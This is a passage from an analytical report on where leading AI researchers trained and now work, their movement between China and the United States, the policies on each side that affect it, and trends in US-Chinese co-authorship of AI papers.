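
Carnegie China attributes the rise in retention to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but does not separate the two effects. According to figures from The Economist, reported by VnEconomy, the share of Chinese graduates who remained in China rose from 30 to 68 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and the share who came back from abroad rose from 12 to 28 per cent. City AM adds that about three-fifths of the 2025 group continued their studies in China.

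VnEconomy does not say what the return rate is a percentage of, but the figures are consistent if it refers to people who left China for graduate school. In 2025 that would be two-fifths of the group, and the 28 per cent of them who returned would be 11 per cent of the whole group. Adding the three-fifths who stayed in China for graduate school gives 71 per cent, slightly above the reported 68 because some people leave after graduate school. By the same reasoning, about four-fifths of the 2019 group left and 12 per cent of them returned, or nearly 10 per cent of the group. Returnees thus made up about a tenth of Chinese-origin authors in both years. People who left had become more than twice as likely to return, but far fewer had left, so nearly all of the growth in retention came from students who stayed in China for graduate school.

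### What happened to the American share

The American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, and the loss of Chinese researchers explains only a small part of that. In a rough breakdown of Carnegie China's counts, half of the decline came from authors who took their first degree in the United States and still worked there, whose share of the world total fell from about 18 to 12 per cent. A fifth came from Chinese-origin authors in the United States, whose share fell from about 15 to 12 per cent. People from other countries account for the rest.

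In both 2022 and 2025, about nine in ten authors who had graduated from American universities had stayed in the United States. But the share of all authors who had graduated from American universities fell from 19.8 per cent to 13.3 per cent as the total number of authors grew much larger. By 2025, slightly more of the sampled authors in the United States had a first degree from China (about 1,250) than from the United States (about 1,210).

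EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports Ma as saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased. They did become a larger part of the American workforce, but the proportion of all Chinese-origin authors who chose the United States fell from 31.8 to 21.2 per cent. Both were possible because the total number of Chinese-origin authors had grown so much.

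The Carnegie Endowment also reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people are now with where they took their first degrees, so it includes someone who moved in 1995 and doesn't measure how many moved in a given year. The fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a change. The American part of the 2022 sample had about 460 Chinese-origin researchers, so a ratio of 46 to one means there were only about ten American-origin researchers in China, and five more or fewer would have changed the ratio substantially.

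These figures also do not capture the latest policies. Someone with a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 may have chosen a graduate school in 2020, so the effects of recent American visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not appear for years.

The Economist projects that by 2028 China could have twice as many of these researchers as the United States if the trend continues. Carnegie China's numbers lead to a similar result, since another three years of the same changes would give China about 54 per cent and the United States 22 per cent. But that would require more than two-thirds of all authors to come from Chinese universities and about four-fifths of those to work in China. Neither is impossible, though growth in both shares must eventually slow.

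### The other countries

Three-quarters of the authors in the 2025 sample work in China or the United States. Europe, excluding Britain, has 6.9 per cent, South Korea 4.7, Britain 3.0 and Singapore 2.6.

The United States relies far more than China on researchers trained in other countries. About 1,050 authors in the American part of the sample, or three in ten, took their first degrees in neither the United States nor China. Of the 4,174 authors in the Chinese part, only 118 were trained abroad, including those trained in the United States. China can grow by educating and keeping its own students, but the United States would lose about two-thirds of its leading researchers if it stopped attracting foreigners.

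Only a tenth of the 411 authors with an Indian first degree worked in India, the lowest retention rate of any country or region in the study. MacroPolo put the figure at one-fifth in 2022 and described India's ability to keep its researchers as growing. The apparent reversal may be real, but MacroPolo's estimate was very imprecise because perhaps 50 or 60 of the 867 people in its sample were Indian.

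South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its researchers, a higher rate than China's, and KAIST, its leading technical university, rose from 15th to third among the institutions where authors work. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University entered the top 20, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which examined the affiliations on every accepted paper, also highlights a university in Abu Dhabi that opened only in 2019. Despite these gains, South Korea had 487 authors in the sample, compared with 3,514 in the United States.

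### Whom the counts miss

Carnegie China could not trace 60 per cent of the authors in its sample. Because the sample is large, these missing authors create more uncertainty than sampling error does. Among the authors it did trace, 660 more worked in China than in the United States. The two countries would be level if 660 more of the 15,397 untraced authors worked in the United States than in China, a lead of just over four percentage points.

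Such a gap is plausible because, as Ma and Yang acknowledge, the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry, and American companies employ many researchers. According to the Hindustan Times, they say this imbalance does not alter the direction of the results for the two countries. Their evidence for the trend is stronger than their evidence for China's present lead. The missing authors would have to differ from the traced ones far more in 2025 than in 2022 to cancel China's swing from 19 points behind to six ahead.

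A bigger weakness is that conference counts give every author equal weight. Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. *Nature* identified the paper as this century's most cited. Yet a conference count treats him the same as the fifth author of a little-read paper. He now has posts at both MIT and Google DeepMind, so a count must either choose one or list him twice. Praas and colleagues found that many leading authors combine academic and company jobs.

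China's lead over the United States in number of AI researchers tends to shrink as the measure becomes more selective. 凤凰网 reports that Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. Among NeurIPS authors the ratio is 1.2 to one. The United States was far ahead among researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2022, a group MacroPolo treats as roughly the top 2 per cent of the field. An earlier study of the 2018 conference by MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9 per cent of the most elite work but about 25 per cent of work in the wider tier. China has gained so much since then that its position at the very top has probably improved too.

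Conference papers are an even poorer guide to frontier laboratories, which have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. A researcher who spends three years on an unpublished training method at OpenAI disappears from the data. Google fell from first to seventh among the institutions where authors work, and the number of companies in the top ten fell from three to one, as Microsoft and Meta dropped out. Google may well employ as many leading researchers as before, since it would also have fallen in the ranking if it had published less or if universities had published more.

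The few figures on the laboratories' own staff vary widely. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among US-based NeurIPS authors the share was 36 per cent, even though this measure counts only first degrees. A leaked list showed that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. That team was new and small, and a leaked list is less reliable than a staff register, but these examples show that the make-up of a conference is not a reliable guide to that of a laboratory. DeepSeek is easier to study because it names its staff on its papers.

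## Who is moving between the two countries, and what holds them back?

Most Chinese researchers who have built careers in American AI stay in the United States. Dozens probably return to China each year, but a few of them now run research at China's biggest technology companies. The larger change is that more Chinese students now stay in China for graduate school and never enter the American system. Tighter American rules on the entry of Chinese students and workers reinforce this trend, as do China's tighter rules on its AI specialists leaving the country.

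### How many go back to China?

The best evidence comes from following the same people over several years. In MacroPolo's sample of authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they were working in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

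Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so the study's 87 out of 100 is close to normal. That is surprising, because the six years included a pandemic, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. But with a sample of only 100 people, the true share leaving for China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. The study also compares only two dates, so it cannot show whether departures sped up towards the end, and it includes nobody who arrived after 2019. Newer arrivals are less likely to have a green card, a house or children at school, and may find it easier to leave.

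A more recent figure suggests that departures have increased. The South Korean journalist 이 writes in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* that at least about 30 key AI researchers moved from the United States to China within a year. The number comes from the Financial Times, which in April 2026 cited three recruiters in China and San Francisco who specialise in AI. They had helped about 30 researchers make the move in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten the year before.

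This figure counts only the moves handled by three recruiters. It leaves out people who deal directly with a Chinese employer and people who go home to start a company, so the real total must be higher. Recruiters also benefit when people believe there is a rush, and these three may just have won more clients. The number itself is not unusual. Ten departures per hundred over six years is about 1.7 per cent a year. Carnegie China's counts imply that roughly 3,100 NeurIPS authors of Chinese origin work in the United States, so about 50 a year would leave for China even at the old rate. The rise from fewer than ten to 30 is better evidence that something has changed, though it covers only two years.

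Statistics for science as a whole show a longer rise in departures. A Stanford centre that studies China's economy found that 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left the country in 2010, and 2,621 left in 2021. About two-thirds of the 2021 group went to mainland China or Hong Kong. These numbers include biologists and chemists, who face different job markets and depend more on government grants than AI researchers do. Part of the rise must also reflect growth in the number of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States.

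Surveys of whether Chinese doctoral students plan to return home conflict. A US government agency surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate at an American university. Four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who graduated in the year to June 2024 planned to stay, according to Mint. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, 59 per cent planned to return to China, up from 38 per cent in 2024. The government census is more reliable for the United States, because LinkedIn's respondents chose to answer and "overseas" includes countries where it may be harder to stay. But the census predates the second Trump administration, and the plans of students in the United States may also have changed since.

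### What the 30-to-one figure counts

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. This widely quoted statistic seems to show a clear American advantage. The Indian news agency IANS took it to mean that one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

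Carnegie China's ratio counts where people are now, not how many have moved, and it leaves out returnees. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, moved from Pittsburgh to Beijing, but the ratio doesn't count him because his first degree is from Tsinghua. The "one" in the ratio stands for people with an American first degree who work in China. The sample of more than 10,000 included only about 40 of them, and some may be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States. The ratio therefore gives some indication of how few Americans China attracts, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers go home.

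The Carnegie Endowment also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a "net loss" of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of authors who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, whenever they moved, so these are not yearly flows either. For China, that is 4,174 minus 5,903. China's net loss fell from about 42 per cent of Chinese-trained authors in the 2022 sample to 29 per cent in the later one. The loss grew in absolute terms, from about 600, because the later sample was more than three times as large.

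### DeepSeek's authors

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI of all 356 people credited on the seven main papers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They found past affiliations for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and only 80 had ever had an American affiliation. Among the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

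The difference between that 70.3 per cent and Sheehan and Zhuang's 10 per cent does not show that returning has become normal. The DeepSeek study starts with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally be in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States and 100 come back. A Beijing laboratory that wants people with American experience will hire mostly from those 100. A survey of those hires would find that nearly all had returned, although 900 of the original 1,000 had stayed in America. A return rate has to be calculated from everyone who went abroad, and DeepSeek's author lists do not include all of those people.

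Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, by contrast, undercounts returnees, because it starts with people who were still in the United States in 2019 and leaves out anyone who had already finished a doctorate and gone home. The share of Chinese researchers who eventually return is probably higher than 10 per cent and almost certainly well below 70 per cent.

The Hoover Institution study concludes that the United States has two problems: its universities train researchers who then leave, and China produces researchers who never needed American training. DeepSeek's researchers are weak evidence of the first problem, for the reason just given, but good evidence of the second, because seven in ten of those with known affiliations had no American affiliation. The true share may be higher, since the 85 people whose careers Johnston and Zegart could not trace are probably junior, with few publications and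 little time to have gone abroad.

Foreign experience may be more common in the company's core group, the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Ten of them, about a third, are known to have worked only in China, compared with more than half of the wider group, though some of the other 21 may have incomplete records. The 80 authors with American affiliations have the most citations, 4,108 on average, but a few heavily cited people can raise an average a lot, so it is a poor guide to the typical member of that group. The study's finding that time spent in the United States did not predict who returned is weaker still, because only 13 people had been there for five years or more.

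### Students who never go

A student's choice of Tsinghua over Stanford for a doctorate probably has more effect on where AI research happens than a researcher's move from Google to ByteDance, although only the researcher's move makes the news.

Researchers tend to stay where they attended graduate school. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 80 per cent of leading researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90 per cent of those who did so in China stayed in China, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024). If those rates also applied to students who would otherwise have gone to an American graduate school, then of every 100 who chose a Chinese one instead, at most ten would later work in the United States, rather than about 80. By comparison, the United States lost 13 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100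 established researchers in six years.

The comparison is rough because MacroPolo's rates cover researchers of every nationality, and students who choose to stay in China may differ from those who leave. Some of those who stay would have returned after an American doctorate anyway. But the difference is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal, and it is consistent with Carnegie China's finding that China now keeps far more of its graduates, even though returnees are still a small part of the total.

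China's top students now seem less inclined to go to the United States. A careers adviser at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about half of its engineering graduates applied to American doctoral programmes before the pandemic, and that only about a fifth do now. This is one adviser's estimate for one university, and it covers applications rather than admissions. Tsinghua is still important because many of the Chinese researchers now at American laboratories took their first degrees there. Its Yao Class, a small programme for gifted computer scientists, was once known for sending students abroad. By the university's count at the end of 2025, more than half of the programme's graduates were working in China as academics, company researchers or founders.

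China was still the second-largest source of foreign students in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year, CNA reported. But homeland-security data cited by Mint show that the number of people from China living in the United States on temporary visas, including those for study and work, fell in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2024, before the newest restrictions.

### Three returnees

Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, in four years, about two fewer than usual. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have gone to Stanford or MIT. His supervisor recalled that he went back to China because he would always have regretted not trying to start a company. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot AI. By late 2025 the company had raised more than a billion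 dollars, and American start-ups were building products on its Kimi models.

If Yang returned to China in 2019, he did so before the pandemic and most of the current visa rules, when China had much less frontier AI work than it does now. His reason was ambition, and a friendlier American visa policy might not have kept him in the United States.

Wu Yonghui had a much longer American career. He studied at Nanjing University and the University of California, Riverside, then spent 17 years at Google, where he worked on its neural translation system and the Gemini models and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he joined ByteDance, where he reportedly leads basic research at Seed, the company's main AI group, and answers directly to the chief executive.

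Yao Shunyu graduated from the Yao Class and earned his doctorate at Princeton. He helped develop ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. At OpenAI he worked on Operator, which controls a computer, and Deep Research, which finds sources and writes reports. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems that train and run them.

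Conference counts give no extra weight to people like Wu and Yao, who decide what large teams work on and how they use scarce chips. Their judgement therefore affects the output of many other people. They also know things that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale and how a leading laboratory chooses which small experiments to follow with a big training run. Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees were similarly influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities, where they will train others.

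The effect of such recruits is easy to overestimate. A company that hires a star from OpenAI usually buys more chips and recruits more staff at the same time, so if its models are better a year later, the star may not be the reason. DeepSeek became one of China's strongest laboratories even though most of its staff had never worked in the United States. Still, 30 well-chosen recruits could matter more to Chinese laboratories than a few hundred average ones, so a small total is a poor reason for American companies to ignore the trend.

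More researchers have followed. Xu Jiang, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, founded a robotics start-up in Shenzhen in 2024. Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini, joined Alibaba in early 2026, and Tian Yonglong, a computer vision specialist who had worked at Google and OpenAI, went to Tencent in July.

### Why people move or stay

Reports differ on how Chinese pay compares with Silicon Valley's. Silicon Valley packages are often double or triple those in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. But Damien Ma of Carnegie China thinks Chinese pay has come fairly close, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on his study. Mint reports that Allen Sun, a Beijing recruiter, flew to California after Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 per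 cent of its staff, and that some of his clients let him match or exceed American salaries.

These accounts probably describe different people. A Chinese company can match an American offer for a few senior hires while paying everyone else much less. The recruiters who spoke to the Financial Times also said that a Chinese offer is sometimes worth more than a larger American one after tax and living costs.

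Authority seems to matter at least as much to senior people. ByteDance and Tencent offered Wu and Yao whole research organisations to run. Many returnees told Mint that Chinese people found it harder to reach leadership posts in American workplaces, often called the bamboo ceiling. Jeff Li, a software engineer, felt that American companies wanted Chinese staff for engineering and would not consider him for product management. He left the Seattle area for Beijing in 2021 and now builds AI agents at a start-up.

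China's factories often attract people who build robots and devices. Shenzhen has more than 100 humanoid-robot companies, and an engineer there can get a replacement motor or sensor quickly, then change the design and try again. Will Wang left Apple in 2018 for this reason and later founded a smart-glasses company, but he told CNA that he would need to be in Silicon Valley if he wanted to lead in AI itself. Shenzhen's strengths do little to attract people who train language models, because they need chips that are easier to get in California.

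Fear and uncertainty push people out. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They also cite a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States, in which 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. But people who think about leaving do not necessarily go, as the 87 who stayed suggest. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, gives cuts to American science funding under the second Trump administration as another reason to leave. Those cuts should affect professors much more than researchers at OpenAI or Google.

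Most of the detailed accounts of people leaving the United States because of its politics are about researchers outside AI. Lu Wuyuan, a medical scientist and American citizen, moved to Fudan University in 2020 after the National Institutes of Health spent two years investigating his Chinese ties. Zhang Kai, who left Yale for a Chinese university in 2026, makes images of the inside of cells. AI researchers have more alternatives, since a company can hire them if a university or grant agency becomes hostile.

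Working in China has its own drawbacks, as many technology companies there expect people to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Lu Zhang, a Silicon Valley investor, still considers the Valley the best place for fast-moving capital, talented colleagues and quick tests of new ideas. Families in California give some researchers a strong reason to stay, though others have ageing parents in China and reason to return. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that, at a guess, 70 per cent of the Chinese AI researchers around him stay in the United States and the rest return to China.

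Ten years ago there were few opportunities to do frontier AI research in China, so anyone who wanted to do it had little choice but to put up with American visa problems. China now has many such opportunities, so visa problems can change the course of a researcher's career. A Princeton student who was considering ByteDance told KrASIA that it was possible to work on the frontier in China too.

### The rules on each side

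| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US entry ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers | June 2020 | Presidential proclamation |
| US fee of $100,000 for new H-1B workers | September 2025 | Presidential proclamation |
| Higher US wage requirements for H-1B workers | 2026 | Proposal |
| Chinese K visa for young foreign scientists | October 2025 | Published regulation |
| Chinese travel approval for AI staff at private companies | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
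| Chinese exit bans to protect technology | In effect from 15 September 2026 | Published State Council rules |
| Chinese travel approval for families | Reported September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

American limits on Chinese students go back to the first Trump administration. A 2020 proclamation bars only those Chinese graduate students and researchers who have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. But MIT Technology Review noted in 2024 that border officers had questioned or turned away quite a few students with valid visas. In 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to revoke the visas of students with links to the Chinese government.

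The $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, mostly affects people whom companies hire from abroad, such as an engineer in Beijing. A Chinese graduate of an American doctoral programme can usually avoid it, because guidance from the US immigration service in October 2025 exempted people who change from a student visa while in the country. Mint still listed the fee in May 2026, along with the administration's proposal for higher wages. But the proclamation that created the fee ran for only twelve months unless the president extended it, so the May report does not show that companies still had to pay it at the end of the year.

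Higher wage requirements would do little to keep out senior researchers at rich laboratories, whose salaries would meet almost any threshold, but would be harder to meet for new graduates at start-ups or universities. That could reduce the supply of future senior researchers even if no well-known researcher were refused entry.

The United States has dropped one of its harshest measures, the China Initiative. The Justice Department started it in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but also prosecuted academics over undisclosed Chinese funding. Many of the cases against researchers collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up a successor, but it did not become law. The attempt may still discourage researchers, who have to consider what Congress might do in five years when they choose where to spend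 their careers.

Supporters of the restrictions worry that Chinese researchers will take valuable methods home. The concern is reasonable in some fields. KrASIA interviewed one Chinese student who was working on sensors with military uses. But Sheehan argues that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that it is hard to imagine thefts that would outweigh this. He is probably right about broad limits on students, which lose many people's contributions to stop a few. His argument is less convincing for a laboratory's most valuable secrets, where one theft could do great harm. Tighter security inside the laboratory would address that risk more directly than a visa rule.

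China, meanwhile, is spending heavily to bring people in. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees, and a district of Shanghai offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists, according to Mint. The K visa lets young foreign graduates in science and technology apply without an invitation from an employer. Carnegie China's data are too old to show whether these measures work, but they do show that China had attracted few foreign researchers, since nearly all the authors working in China also took their first degrees there.

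China is making it harder for its specialists to travel. University researchers, nuclear scientists and executives at state companies have long needed permission to go abroad. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Beijing had extended controls to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives now also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people of the requirement and planned to extend it to more.

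Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the family controls. The reports are plausible because the controls they describe extend an existing system. But nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it, and the sources did not know whether the family controls cover everyone already subject to travel approval.

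The State Council issued public exit rules on 31 July 2026. According to InfoCom, they let the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving for months or years if those citizens break export controls and thereby threaten the country's industrial or technological security. The Business Times describes the rules as also covering "potential violations", which would let officials act on a suspicion. An engineer who takes technical knowledge to a foreign employer could plausibly fall under the rules and has no easy way to know in advance, though the rules do not require every AI engineer to ask permission before a holiday.

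Beijing has also acted against companies that try to leave. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to unwind the deal, and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. The purchase had made officials more afraid of losing people and technology, though Bloomberg's sources did not tie the travel controls directly to the deal. Founders who register a company abroad may not put it beyond Beijing's reach if its people and technology came from China.

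The Chinese controls could work against the subsidies. A researcher at Google considering an offer from Tencent now has to weigh the chance that, after going home, they won't be free to leave again. The family rule makes this worse for people whose children grew up in California. The controls also give ambitious young engineers in China a reason to go abroad early, before they become important enough to need permission. But American visa policy makes entry hardest for people who have not yet built a record.

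## How much do American and Chinese researchers still work together?

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. But joint papers are a shrinking share of what China publishes, because Chinese research has grown much faster than collaboration with Americans. Across advanced technologies, the total amount of joint work has also fallen since 2019. In AI it was still rising slightly in 2021, but there is less evidence for later years.

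### Joint papers at NeurIPS

Joint papers by American and Chinese institutions are uncommon at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. The magazine WIRED used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to search the papers accepted in 2025 and found that 141 of 5,290 had authors at institutions in both countries. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 did. The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, while their share of the conference fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Neither change is strong evidence of a trend. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference in share at least this large about one time in three.

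The 2.7 per cent is also a share of all papers, including those from Europe and elsewhere. If papers divide between the two countries roughly as authors do in Carnegie China's sample, joint work comes to at most 8 per cent of American papers and 7 per cent of Chinese ones. The true figures may be higher, because authors print their affiliations in many formats and an automated search can miss some. The comparison between years is more reliable because the same errors probably affected both years.

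WIRED also counted how often researchers used models from the other country. Meta's Llama appeared in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen in 63 with authors at American ones. Researchers can use a model without working with its developers, so these papers show dependence on the other country's work rather than collaboration with its researchers.

### Why the counts disagree

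Larger studies first need a way to identify which papers are about AI. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu et al.) compared four published search strategies on the same database, covering the same ten years. The narrowest found 13,310 articles and the broadest 532,314. Much of the excess came from search terms such as "logistic regression", a statistical method common in medical papers unrelated to AI.

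Totals for joint work therefore differ. MERICS cites a database with 64,325 Chinese-American AI papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the United States wrote with Britain. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using Georgetown University data, gives just over 46,000 for the past decade. Both counts put the two countries first among all pairs, but the difference between the counts doesn't show whether collaboration grew or shrank.

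A bigger source of confusion is whether joint papers are counted as a share of all papers or only of international ones. According to Liu and colleagues, 14 per cent of American AI articles from 1991 to 2019 had a co-author in China and 41 per cent had a co-author in some foreign country, so China took part in about a third of the international articles. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70 per cent of their AI papers without foreign co-authors and less than 12 per cent with Americans. If the true figures are close to those limits, Americans took part in about two-fifths of China's international AI papers.

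These shares can also move in opposite directions. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 papers published up to 2021, found that American researchers were increasingly likely to write with Chinese ones, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States had fallen slightly since 2017. Both rates count the same joint papers, but each is divided by that country's own total, so China's rate can fall even when the number of joint papers rises. Suppose each country publishes 10,000 papers, 1,000 of them joint. If joint papers then rise to 1,200, American papers to 11,000 and Chinese papers to 15,000, the joint share rises from 10 to about 11 per cent in the United States and falls from 10 to 8 per cent in China.

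The same thing has happened to China's collaboration with the world as a whole. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) examined Chinese publications in all fields. Its totals imply that papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, but their share fell from 23 to 18 per cent because purely domestic papers more than doubled. The study is a conference draft, and its figures need some care. For instance, it gives the growth in China's total publications as 54 per cent, but its own counts imply 117.

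Wagner's main finding is that the international share fell less in fields with military uses than in health fields. It fell by three to six percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar fields, and by eight to 24 in psychology, nursing and other health fields. The opposite pattern would be expected if the security policies that governments have introduced since 2018, such as disclosure rules and limits on funding, had frightened researchers away from foreign partners. Wagner thinks researchers kept their most valuable partnerships and gave up the ones that mattered less. She also found that Chinese computer scientists were using fewer security-related words in titles and abstracts, even as such words became more common worldwide. That result is preliminary, and it could reflect a change in research topics as well as caution.

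ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. ASPI is an Australian think tank that has long warned about research links with China. It analysed more than seven million papers in 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part, and found that US-Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019 and then declined. The share of China's international collaborations that involved Americans fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter in the latest figures. ASPI attributes the decline to policies such as the China Initiative, but its evidence is mainly that the timing roughly fits.

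The two studies can both be right, because Wagner counts foreign partners of every nationality, while ASPI counts Americans separately. Chinese researchers can keep working with foreigners at nearly the old rate while replacing Americans with partners from other countries, and ASPI reports growing links with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. American policy may therefore have changed whom Chinese scientists work with more than how much they collaborate with foreigners.

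ASPI's most dramatic claim is that the "intensity" of US-Chinese collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. It defines intensity as

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂),

where C is the amount of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total outputs. A paper adds less to C if it also has authors from other countries. The square root stops the larger country from dominating the result, but the measure still demands a great deal of collaboration when output grows quickly. ASPI's dataset has five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and China's share of them rose from 13 to nearly 40 per cent, so Chinese output grew about 15-fold. If American output merely doubled, joint work would have to grow more than fivefold (√(15 × 2) ≈ 5.5) to keep intensity level. Collaboration could thus return to its 2005 intensity with several times as many joint papers as in 2005.

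US-Chinese collaboration seems to have held up longer in AI than in other fields. Joint research across all fields fell by 5 per cent in 2021, according to Japanese government analysts cited by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's own count of joint AI papers rose by about 3 per cent that year. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, also put the turning point for AI after 2021. They studied 1.4 million papers and divided the period since 2000 into four phases: a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise as a second centre from 2010 to 2016, a peak in collaboration from 2017 to 2021 despite political tension, and what they call "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025.

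By their account, China now leads in the number of papers, while the United States keeps more influence over the network's structure. They attribute the split increasingly to politics. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. But ChatGPT came out the following month, and the commercial boom it set off gave companies everywhere more reason to keep their methods secret, so the dates alone cannot separate the effects of politics from those of commerce.

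Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, ask how much the two countries would collaborate if nationality made no difference. For each year they built random networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partners and its total amount of international collaboration. They measured how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers was from the random average. This corrects for size. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but France accounted for 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations and 5 per cent of Italy's.

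Between 2000 and 2021, the number of US-Chinese papers grew but fell further below what the random networks predicted. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. Some of the widening could be a statistical effect, because the same percentage shortfall equals more standard deviations as the numbers grow. But the result held when Gallo and colleagues corrected for the variance of their model and when they tried another method of randomising. The finding is compatible with Digital Science's data from 2000 to 2024. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises those data as showing that China is the United States' strongest AI collaborator. Two countries that dominate the field would be each other's largest partners even if their researchers were somewhat reluctant to work together.

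That reluctance isn't necessarily political. Distance, language and time zones also discourage collaboration, and researchers in large countries have more potential partners at home. The gap was already widening in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative. Gallo and colleagues found that the biggest producers of AI research were mostly drifting apart, including the leading countries within Europe.

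### What co-authorship misses

Counts of co-authored papers go by where the authors work, so they miss much of the contact between the two countries. If a Tsinghua graduate at Stanford writes a paper with another at Google in California, it counts as purely American. This must happen often, since so many researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China.

Counts of co-authored papers also miss ties formed during doctoral training. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, did his doctoral training at Carnegie Mellon, but Moonshot's papers count as joint work only if a co-author is at an American institution. Two former students of the same professor, one in Pittsburgh and one in Beijing, may discuss ideas for years without publishing together. Conferences allow more casual contact. KrASIA described recruiters at NeurIPS 2025 who spoke English and Chinese and represented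 a company with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing.

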